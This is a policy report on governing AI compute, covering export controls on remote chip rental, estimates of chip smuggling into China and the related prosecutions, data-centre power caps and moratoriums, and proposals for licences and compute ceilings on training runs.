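*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) reports that BIS still did not regard cloud computing as an export in January 2026. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22, would amend the export control statute to cover remote access.

In November, BIS used its existing powers to regulate the chips instead of the rental. The 12 million TPP threshold in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to a supplier only if the supplier knows its chips will serve Chinese companies on that scale. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security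 threat.

The threshold is low for frontier training. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, chips with that combined speed would take about four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run, a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese developer that wants to train a leading model abroad will almost certainly need a data centre whose chips require a licence.

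Inference is harder to control than training because a company can divide it among separate sites, each below the threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share work and data as a unified whole. Training a model across several sites would probably make them linked, but answering different customers' questions at each site might not.

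The rule also applies when a data centre that already has its chips starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Centres that were doing so before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. Morrison Foerster also expect disputes over earlier arrangements, because BIS's assertions about their legal status are contestable.

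### How many chips smugglers have moved

In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) forecast that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year. By 2025 its researchers thought this forecast had been too low. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

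The team reached the estimate by simulating small consignments passing through resellers and larger ones bought by cloud companies. They ran the simulation many times, drawing the number of buyers and the size of orders from ranges based on press reports. In the median result, smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year. The team also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers claimed a combined stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, but the team considered their figures unreliable.

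Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled up to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would provide the same computing speed. Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways. For the diversion estimate, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up for cases nobody had noticed, which gave a median of 530,000. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China (probably between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

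The agreement between the two methods is only limited reassurance because both draw on some of the same reports. Two cases, involving Super Micro Computer's servers and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about nine-tenths of the listed diversions. The Megaspeed figure came from the gap between the number of Nvidia chips the company had imported, at least 136,000, and the number Nvidia had counted at Megaspeed's sites, about 86,000. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 had gone to China.

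The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions are real, and investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million if they have found a tenth, and fewer than 200,000 if they have found four-fifths. Epoch AI's central assumption is about a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, but no direct measurement exists to check it.

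Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

The table compares the smuggling estimate with other sources of computing power.

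| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Diversions publicly alleged by the end of 2025 | About 282,000 |
| Total smuggled by the end of 2025, Epoch AI median | 660,000 |
| H20 chips imported lawfully, 2024 to April 2025 | About 220,000 |
| All lawful imports and domestic production, implied by Epoch AI's ratios | Roughly 1.2 million |
| All compute available to China, including rentals | 2.8 million |

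The last figure is from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Subtracting the smuggled, imported and Chinese-made chips leaves around a million H100-equivalents rented abroad. This estimate is very rough because it mixes two teams' figures, but renting may well have supplied more computing power than smuggling did. Renting was mostly legal until November.

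Smuggling looks less important when measured in chips than in computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, seven times CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled. Most of the legal chips were H800s and H20s. If all had been H20s, their combined computing power would have equalled only about 150,000 H100s, compared with 103,000 for the smuggled chips in CNAS's estimate.

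### Guilty pleas and allegations

The largest US prosecution for chip smuggling began in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Steven Chang, a former manager of its Taiwanese business, and Willy Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors value the servers involved at about $2.5 billion, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). According to the indictment, most of the servers went to China, but it gives specifics for only $510 million worth, which allegedly arrived in the spring of 2025.

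Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. Of the other two, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in 2027, and Chang is still at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a Houston case, and that authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s for the company and cites the plea deal as evidence that the chips reached China. Two other businessmen were in custody on smuggling and export charges when the department announced the case.

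Other cases involve fewer chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced conspiracy charges against four people in a Florida case. Epoch AI lists 400 older A100 chips for that case. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three defendants sought chips worth millions of dollars from a California supplier to ship to China through Thailand.

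EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five federal cases. Some have pleaded guilty and courts have entered judgments, but in one case a judge excluded key evidence. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors acknowledged that exports to the declared destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, did not need a licence at the time. The November rule now requires a licence for exports to both countries, and to Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

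An indictment that the Justice Department unsealed on 8 December 2026 accuses a Chinese electronics executive of acting for Megaspeed in a plot, shared with other businessmen, to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The allegation makes it more likely that at least some of the 50,000 missing chips went to China, but no court has tested it. House Democrats had already asked for records of an earlier investigation amid questions about whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

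Singapore also charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over server transactions worth $390 million. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China.

### Profits, penalties and the chance of being caught

BIS is a small agency for this task. CNAS reported in 2025 that its enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew. Smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS's enforcement budget was $55 million a year. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, and CNAS argued that the increase would pay for itself in fines.

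Inspections have been unreliable. Officials can visit a buyer to check that exported goods are where they should be, but prosecutors allege that the Super Micro conspirators deceived Commerce Department inspectors in December 2025. Early suspicion did not lead to quick prosecution either. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public.

One reported deal has enough detail to apply the deterrence condition, under which evasion is profitable if the gain exceeds the cost of hiding it plus the expected penalty. A reseller charged $103 million for about 2,000 chips that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer. The gross gain was about $53 million, before the smugglers' other costs. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $206 million here. Leaving aside the cost of hiding the deal, a smuggler who cared only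 about money would go ahead if the chance of paying the full fine was below about 26 per cent.

That is close to Epoch AI's assumed detection rate, but that rate overstates the chance of a fine because it also counts cases that come to light only in the press. CNAS found that smuggling of American technology to China had rarely led to penalties. If the chance of being fined is one in twenty, the expected fine is about $10 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to remove the profit. Dealers inside China are safer still, because selling these chips is legal there and American courts can rarely reach them. People living in the United States also risk prison, which this calculation leaves out.

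To make detection more likely, CNAS recommended that exporters notify BIS whenever controlled chips change hands abroad, and that informants receive a share of any penalty. A similar reward programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission has helped the agency collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for such a programme in April 2025.

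The gain from smuggling also depends on what China can buy legally. After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips reached China in about three months, according to the *Financial Times*. Licensed H200 sales should reduce the premium buyers pay for smuggled chips, but probably not by much while so few licensed H200s are arriving.

### Checking where a chip is

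CNAS also proposed that chip designers add software that would let owners prove their chips were outside China. One method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so no signal can make the round trip in less than 17 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. A slow reply is inconclusive because network congestion could also cause it.

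BIS could make regular checks a condition of export licences under its existing powers. The Chip Security Act would make tracking technology compulsory, whereas the November rule relies on licences and customer checks. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports that Congress approved the bill on 26 March 2026, but this was probably a committee vote, not passage into law.

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building secret access or a remote off switch into its chips would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. The concern about trust had some basis, as Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20. The CNAS proposal is narrower than that, because a chip can answer a timing check without revealing its owner's data or letting anyone switch it off. Nvidia also distinguished compulsory features from software that customers choose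 to install, and it has since developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location. Smugglers have no reason to install it, so the disagreement is now mainly about whether location checks should be compulsory.

Nvidia has also played down smuggling, arguing that data centres built from smuggled products are a poor investment because they get no official support. Buyers evidently disagree, since resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. Nvidia announced a new compliance officer on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive was about to face questions in Congress. The officer will report to the chief executive and the board.

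A customer in China may be renting a chip that passes every location check in Malaysia. BIS depends largely on data-centre operators to detect this, though they would lose the rent if they turned the customer away. Its January 2026 policy for chips such as the H200 requires licence applicants to list remote users with Chinese parent companies, and requires recipients of the chips to screen their customers.

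## Caps on the energy and power used by AI

Smuggled, rented and legally imported chips all need electricity, and utilities already meter it. A government can therefore limit AI through the power a data centre draws, without knowing who made its chips or how the owner got them. However, most existing limits on data-centre electricity are meant to protect household bills, local grids or the climate, not to address dangerous AI.

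### Power, energy, connections and efficiency

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, in megawatts (MW). Energy is the total it uses over time, in megawatt-hours (MWh), so a site that draws 100 MW for ten hours uses 1,000 MWh. A power cap slows training, but a developer can still finish a large run by training for longer. A yearly energy cap limits the total computation a developer can do in a year, however slowly it runs.

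A ban on new grid connections doesn't limit computation at existing sites. Their owners can replace old chips with more efficient ones and get more computation from the same connection, so the ban favours companies that connected early.

Some governments instead set a target for power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total energy entering a site divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overheads use half a unit of energy for every unit that the computers use. A PUE target doesn't limit the size of the site.

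### From megawatts to training compute

The link between electricity and training compute is

training compute = power × time × operations per joule × utilisation.

A joule is one watt for one second, so a chip's operations per joule equal its operations per second per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule for Nvidia's H100 chip alone. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double the power per chip, to about 1,400 watts, which lowers the figure to about 7.1 × 10^11.

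Suppose a developer has 100 MW for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and its chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed. The total is

10^8 × (7.8 × 10^6) × (7.1 × 10^11) × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

About 71,000 chips would supply that much compute, which is more than twice California's threshold. A run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would take 41 days at 100 MW, 82 days at 50 MW and nearly seven months at 20 MW. Each version would use about 98,000 MWh. A 50 MW power cap would rule out only the fastest version, while a yearly energy cap of 90,000 MWh would rule out all three.

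The result depends on the assumed utilisation and power per chip. Utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent would give 1.1 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40 per cent of the power in AI data centres to the chips, which would mean 1,750 watts for each H100 and lower the central estimate to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same page still lists chip energy efficiency as improving by roughly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a fixed 100 MW cap allows much more computation within a few years.

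| Years after the cap starts | FLOP from 100 MW over 90 days | Power needed for the original 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 71 MW |
| 2 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 51 MW |
| 3 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 36 MW |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 19 MW |

These figures assume that the developer always has the newest chips. Data centres also contain older ones, and the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved slightly more slowly, by 34 per cent a year up to early 2025. A power cap might lead developers to replace old chips sooner, though, because better chips would be one of the few ways to get more computation from a capped site.

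Efficiency gains erode a power cap faster than a FLOP threshold because both better chips and better algorithms weaken the cap. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months and chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, the effective compute available from 100 MW roughly quadruples each year.

### One bill about AI risk, many about electricity

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed the main American limit on data centres that is partly about AI risk. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, released by Sanders's office in March 2026, described their bill as a reasonable pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*,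 2026).

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers, and keep data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change.

The bill covers a site above 20 megawatts if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. Two eight-chip H100 servers draw about 20 kilowatts, so this test would separate AI data centres from many ordinary ones. The bill also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power, but does not define the phrase.

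Its drafters anticipated several ways around a simple power limit. Connected sites under common control would count as one, and the ban on upgrades would stop owners from installing better chips in an existing building. To keep AI data centres from simply moving abroad, the bill would forbid exports of computing hardware to AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. But existing data centres could keep training models, so the bill would slow the growth of computing power without capping it.

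State and local measures have mostly had other aims. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a pause on large data centres in July 2026 so that the state could work out how to measure their electricity and water demand and their effects on communities, Scientific American reported. Voters who backed local restrictions in November were worried about electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also lists pollution among their concerns.

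### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

Some of the longest-running pauses on data-centre construction are outside the United States. By August 2026 many jurisdictions around the world had such moratoriums, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026).

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It resumed in 2022 with a small pilot scheme that required a PUE of 1.3 or better, and the following year it divided about 80 MW among four applicants. In the meantime, data-centre developers built heavily in Johor, across the border in Malaysia. The pause was not the only cause, because Johor also had cheaper land and power, but much of the demand that Singapore turned away remained. Malaysia later became one of the places where Chinese AI developers could rent restricted chips.

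Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres for a year in 2019. They then allowed limited growth in chosen areas and required new sites to reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2.

Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, has in effect refused new data-centre connections around Dublin since about 2022. Data centres still used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015, partly because companies with existing contracts kept using more of the capacity they had reserved. Other companies sought gas connections to generate their own power. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator decided that large new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand in order to connect to the grid.

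On-site generation can satisfy a rule meant to protect the grid, because it leaves more electricity for everyone else, but it would defeat a rule meant to limit dangerous AI.

### New York's line at 50 MW

Maine almost became the first American state with a moratorium on large data centres. Its legislature passed a bill to block new data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026).

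New York's legislature also chose 20 MW for a one-year ban, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *New York* (2026). Hochul's order of 14 July instead stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits to data centres with a peak load of 50 MW or more, according to *Effective Immediately* (2026), a summary by the law firm Barclay Damon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that projects that need no such permit can still go ahead.

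Davis Polk (2026) told clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they could restructure them to fall below the 50 MW threshold. A planned AI campus in Niagara Falls would start at 25 MW and later pass 50, but according to DC Byte's *What New York's Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market*, phasing is unlikely to get such a project around the pause. It is less clear whether the pause applies to a former cryptocurrency mine whose owner wants another 200 MW from the grid, and the environmental department would not tell Gothamist.

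DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center* notes that the plant's capacity is just under the level that requires approval from the Welsh government. One project does not show statistical bunching, and no New York developer is known to have followed Davis Polk's suggestion. Still, the Cardiff plant is stronger evidence of bunching than anyone has found for FLOP thresholds.

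A data centre just below New York's threshold would also be large enough for frontier training. On the H100 figures above, a 49 MW site could perform 10^26 FLOP in 84 days. That doesn't matter to a state concerned about its grid, but it would be a serious flaw in a rule meant to limit AI risk.

Local opposition may have stopped more construction in New York than the order has. The Uptime Institute (2026) found that of eight recently proposed projects, three were cancelled after local opposition and only one won approval. One developer abandoned a 1,000 MW campus when the town of East Fishkill imposed a three-year moratorium. Projects still waiting for a grid connection in the state total about 12,000 MW, or around 30 per cent of existing grid capacity.

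Legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres by July, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Oregon's governor has since asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD calls a de facto moratorium.

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and only one town voted in favour of them, according to reports collected in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, megawatt caps, zoning decisions and purely advisory questions among the types of measure. The results are strong evidence that people do not want data centres nearby, but weaker evidence that they support limiting AI. A developer that loses in one town can also try another.

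### xAI's gas turbines

Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid could not supply enough electricity in time, so the company brought in portable gas turbines, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The turbines run in Southaven, Mississippi, and send electricity across the state line. The legal dispute is about whether generators on trailers count as a power plant.

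Under the US Clean Air Act, large stationary sources of pollution generally need permits, while separate rules cover mobile ones. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would be exempt (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

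The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. It counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, and estimated that they could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By July state regulators had counted 69 turbines, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. The plant's capacity was then about 1,775 MW, comparable to that of the largest power plants in Mississippi.

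The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had meanwhile changed the definition of a temporary turbine. Under a rule described in its *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), turbines that stay at a site for up to 24 months face lighter requirements. If a turbine stays longer, the EPA treats it as never having been temporary, and the owner cannot restart the 24-month period by replacing it with another unit.

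The rule could also allow a much larger exemption. It would exclude portable turbines that count as nonroad engines, a category of mobile source, but the law firm Clark Hill explains that this takes effect only if the EPA adopts emission standards for such turbines. Owners would then no longer need the permits required for new stationary sources.

In July xAI, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). The company expects the removal to take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*). It still intends to generate its own power. In November, *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the company's installation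 of eight converted jet engines to avoid waiting years for the grid.

The Justice Department has sided with the company and moved in June to dismiss the NAACP's case, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, and four days later the government filed a new claim to establish that it could end the suit. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the EPA had brought no enforcement case of its own and that Mississippi's regulator had found the temporary turbines did not need permits under its air plan.

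On 30 October Brown ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state's opinion did not bind the court. Her ruling lets the case continue, but she has not found that xAI broke the law.

Such a project might be profitable even if the company lost in court. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. The 27 turbines in the complaint averaged about 18 MW, so each could support roughly $180 million to $220 million of annual revenue. If the court counted one violation per turbine, the fine would be at most about a quarter of that revenue. Profit would be lower than revenue, and a court could find several violations per turbine or order the plant to stop. But a company that expects to wait years for a grid connection has a strong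 reason to take the risk.

The case shows that a power cap can fail if regulators measure power in the wrong place. A limit on grid connections would not have covered the turbines. Even a limit on total power would have depended on two states sharing information, because the generation was in one and the computing in the other.

### Why a better ratio can mean more electricity

Suppose a data centre's computers use 60 MW and its cooling and other overheads use 30 MW. The site draws 90 MW in total, so its PUE is 1.5. The owner then expands the computers to 100 MW and installs better cooling, which cuts the overheads to 20 MW. The PUE improves to 1.2, but the site now draws 120 MW, a third more than before.

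PUE can also get worse when a site saves energy. Suppose the original owner had bought servers that did the same work with half the electricity, so that the computers used 30 MW. If cooling fell only to 20 MW, because some of it runs regardless of load, the PUE would rise to about 1.67 even though total power had dropped from 90 to 50 MW. An owner judged on PUE alone would have a reason not to buy the more efficient servers.

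Adding a PUE target to a power cap can let developers train with more compute. At a site capped at 90 MW, improving the PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the power available to computers from 60 to 75 MW, enough for 25 per cent more compute. This helps a city that wants more useful work from its electricity, but it undermines a regulator's attempt to limit training.

Better chips have not reduced total consumption. Each year up to early 2025, the leading AI supercomputers became about a third more efficient, but their performance grew 2.5-fold, so their power needs doubled. According to Epoch AI, the computing power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

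### Meters as a limit and as a check

Electricity is easier to observe than training compute, because utilities already meter it and large sites are hard to hide. But officials may still take months to count equipment in plain view, as the Southaven turbines show.

Regulators cannot tell from a meter how the owner uses the electricity. A site drawing 100 MW for 90 days might be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or running weather forecasts. A cap low enough to prevent dangerous training would also cut off harmless uses. Exempting inference would require inspectors to look inside the data centre, and the power limit would lose much of its simplicity.

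Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10,000 MW run across a dozen locations thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build much larger single sites first. A cap on each site would encourage them to split their runs sooner. The Sanders bill counts "otherwise connected" sites together, but it is unclear whether a data link between distant buildings would count as a connection. BIS's November export rule is clearer because it adds up data centres that share work over a network.

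Energy records would be more useful for checking other rules. Suppose a developer reported a single training run of 10^25 FLOP at a 100 MW site. Based on the H100 figures, that run would take about four days. If the site had run at full power for 90 days, an inspector would have reason to ask what it did during the other 86. The site might have been serving customers, but the developer would need records to show this.

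## Licences for training runs and ceilings on their size

Electricity records can reveal that a developer trained more than it reported, but only after the training is done. Licences and ceilings (caps on training compute) apply before it starts. A licensing authority can approve a run it considers safe, while a ceiling allows no exceptions. Both are still proposals for AI, and some schemes would require licences for large training runs and ban any run above a higher ceiling.

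### From application to revocation

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out one of the more detailed licensing schemes. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Developers in the United States would register any planned training run above 10^25 FLOP. Any further requirements would depend on how independently the model can act, how wide a range of tasks it can do, and whether it matches human experts. According to the book's *Appendixes*, a model strong in two of these respects would need only registration before training. For a model strong in all three, which is how Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a national authority would first have to approve a safety and security plan.

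The chips could enforce the licence during training. *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, describes hardware that performs a set amount of computation and then needs a new signed permission to continue. The authority would see how much computation the chips had done, but not the developer's data or model.

The finished model needs a second approval before release. The developer submits a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. For AGI, the developer must also show that the model has an off switch that nobody can remove. If the authority later revokes the licence, it withholds the next permission the chips need, and they stop running the model.

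The first decision is probably the hardest. An official can check the planned compute before training but has to guess whether the finished model will match human experts. A developer that wants to avoid the approval stage has an incentive to predict modest abilities.

A ceiling avoids this guesswork, since the official needs only the compute total. But a developer cannot win an exception by showing that a particular large model is safe. In Aguirre's scheme, governments would first have to agree to raise the ceiling.

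### The proposals and their numbers

Licensing became prominent in the American debate in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He thought compute was the easiest way to define that scale, though perhaps not the best, and expected the compute threshold to change as algorithms improved.

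The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. It proposed an independent body that would license companies developing general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, and could audit applicants. The framework didn't specify a compute threshold. The senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, sets one at 10^26 FLOP but doesn't require a licence to train. Developers of models above the threshold would have to take part in a federal testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

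SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also did not require a licence for training runs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required safety protocols before training and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. Developers would not have needed the board's consent to start training.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the strictest compute limits. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor training between 10^22 and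 10^24. People could keep using existing models during the halt, which might last for decades.

California legislators proposed a pause on self-improving AI on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as a temporary moratorium, and The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes it to Senator Jerry McNerney. His bill is probably SB 11, which Mowshowitz calls "an outright moratorium". Nothing in these accounts suggests a limit on the size of a training run, so the bill appears to restrict an activity rather than set a compute ceiling. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White.

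A bill that Senator Sanders unveiled in September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

| Proposal | Where duties or permission begin | Ceiling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, 2023 | An unspecified scale of capabilities | None | Suggestion to senators |
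| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, 2023 | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | None | Outline for a law |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP: federal testing before release | None | Introduced September 2025 |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP: registration. AGI: approval before training | 10^27 FLOP in total; 10^20 FLOP/s when running | Essay |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty |
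| California's SB 11, 2026 | No reported compute figure | Temporary moratorium on self-improving AI | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

The two compute ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000 because they have different purposes. Keep the Future Human uses its ceiling only to prevent superintelligence, and concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. It proposes licences and strict legal liability to deal with AGI. Aguirre's second limit restricts how fast a trained system can run, and corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed.

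Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it exceeded the compute of any system trained by early 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer would now need only about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to match the capability that 10^27 FLOP would have produced then. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so this ceiling would not have restricted them.

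Scher and colleagues set their treaty's ceiling below the compute already used for some near-frontier models. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, renting chips for a run at the ceiling would cost about $700,000. Many companies and universities could afford to exceed it, but very few could reach 10^27 FLOP.

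### Why a ceiling is under more strain

The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30 per cent in compute estimates, so a developer may pass 10^25 FLOP without reporting it. Because 10^25 is a reporting threshold, the developer can file the missed notification later. If it were a ceiling, the developer would already have trained a forbidden model.

This might be impossible to fix. *The Closing Window* explains that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and that the largest public models' weights take up only about a terabyte. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

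A ceiling also makes small counting errors matter to more developers. A company planning a run three times the size of a reporting threshold will file its report and carry on, so it has little reason to argue about a few per cent of the count. If the threshold were a ceiling, the company would have to cut its run to the limit, as would every other company planning to exceed it. All of them would benefit from a narrower definition of training compute, and from investing in whatever the definition leaves out.

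A developer also gains more by cheating under a ceiling, because it gets a model that its rivals are not allowed to build. Under a licence, the gain depends on what the developer expects the authority to do. If it expects approval in a month, it gains only that month by starting early. If it expects a refusal, the incentive to cheat is as strong as under a ceiling. A slow authority will tempt even developers with safe models to start without a licence.

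### What counts as one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and uses another 6 × 10^23 to improve it a year later. Each stage is within the draft treaty's ceiling, but the total of 1.2 × 10^24 exceeds it. This is legal only if officials apply the ceiling to each training run rather than to the model's total.

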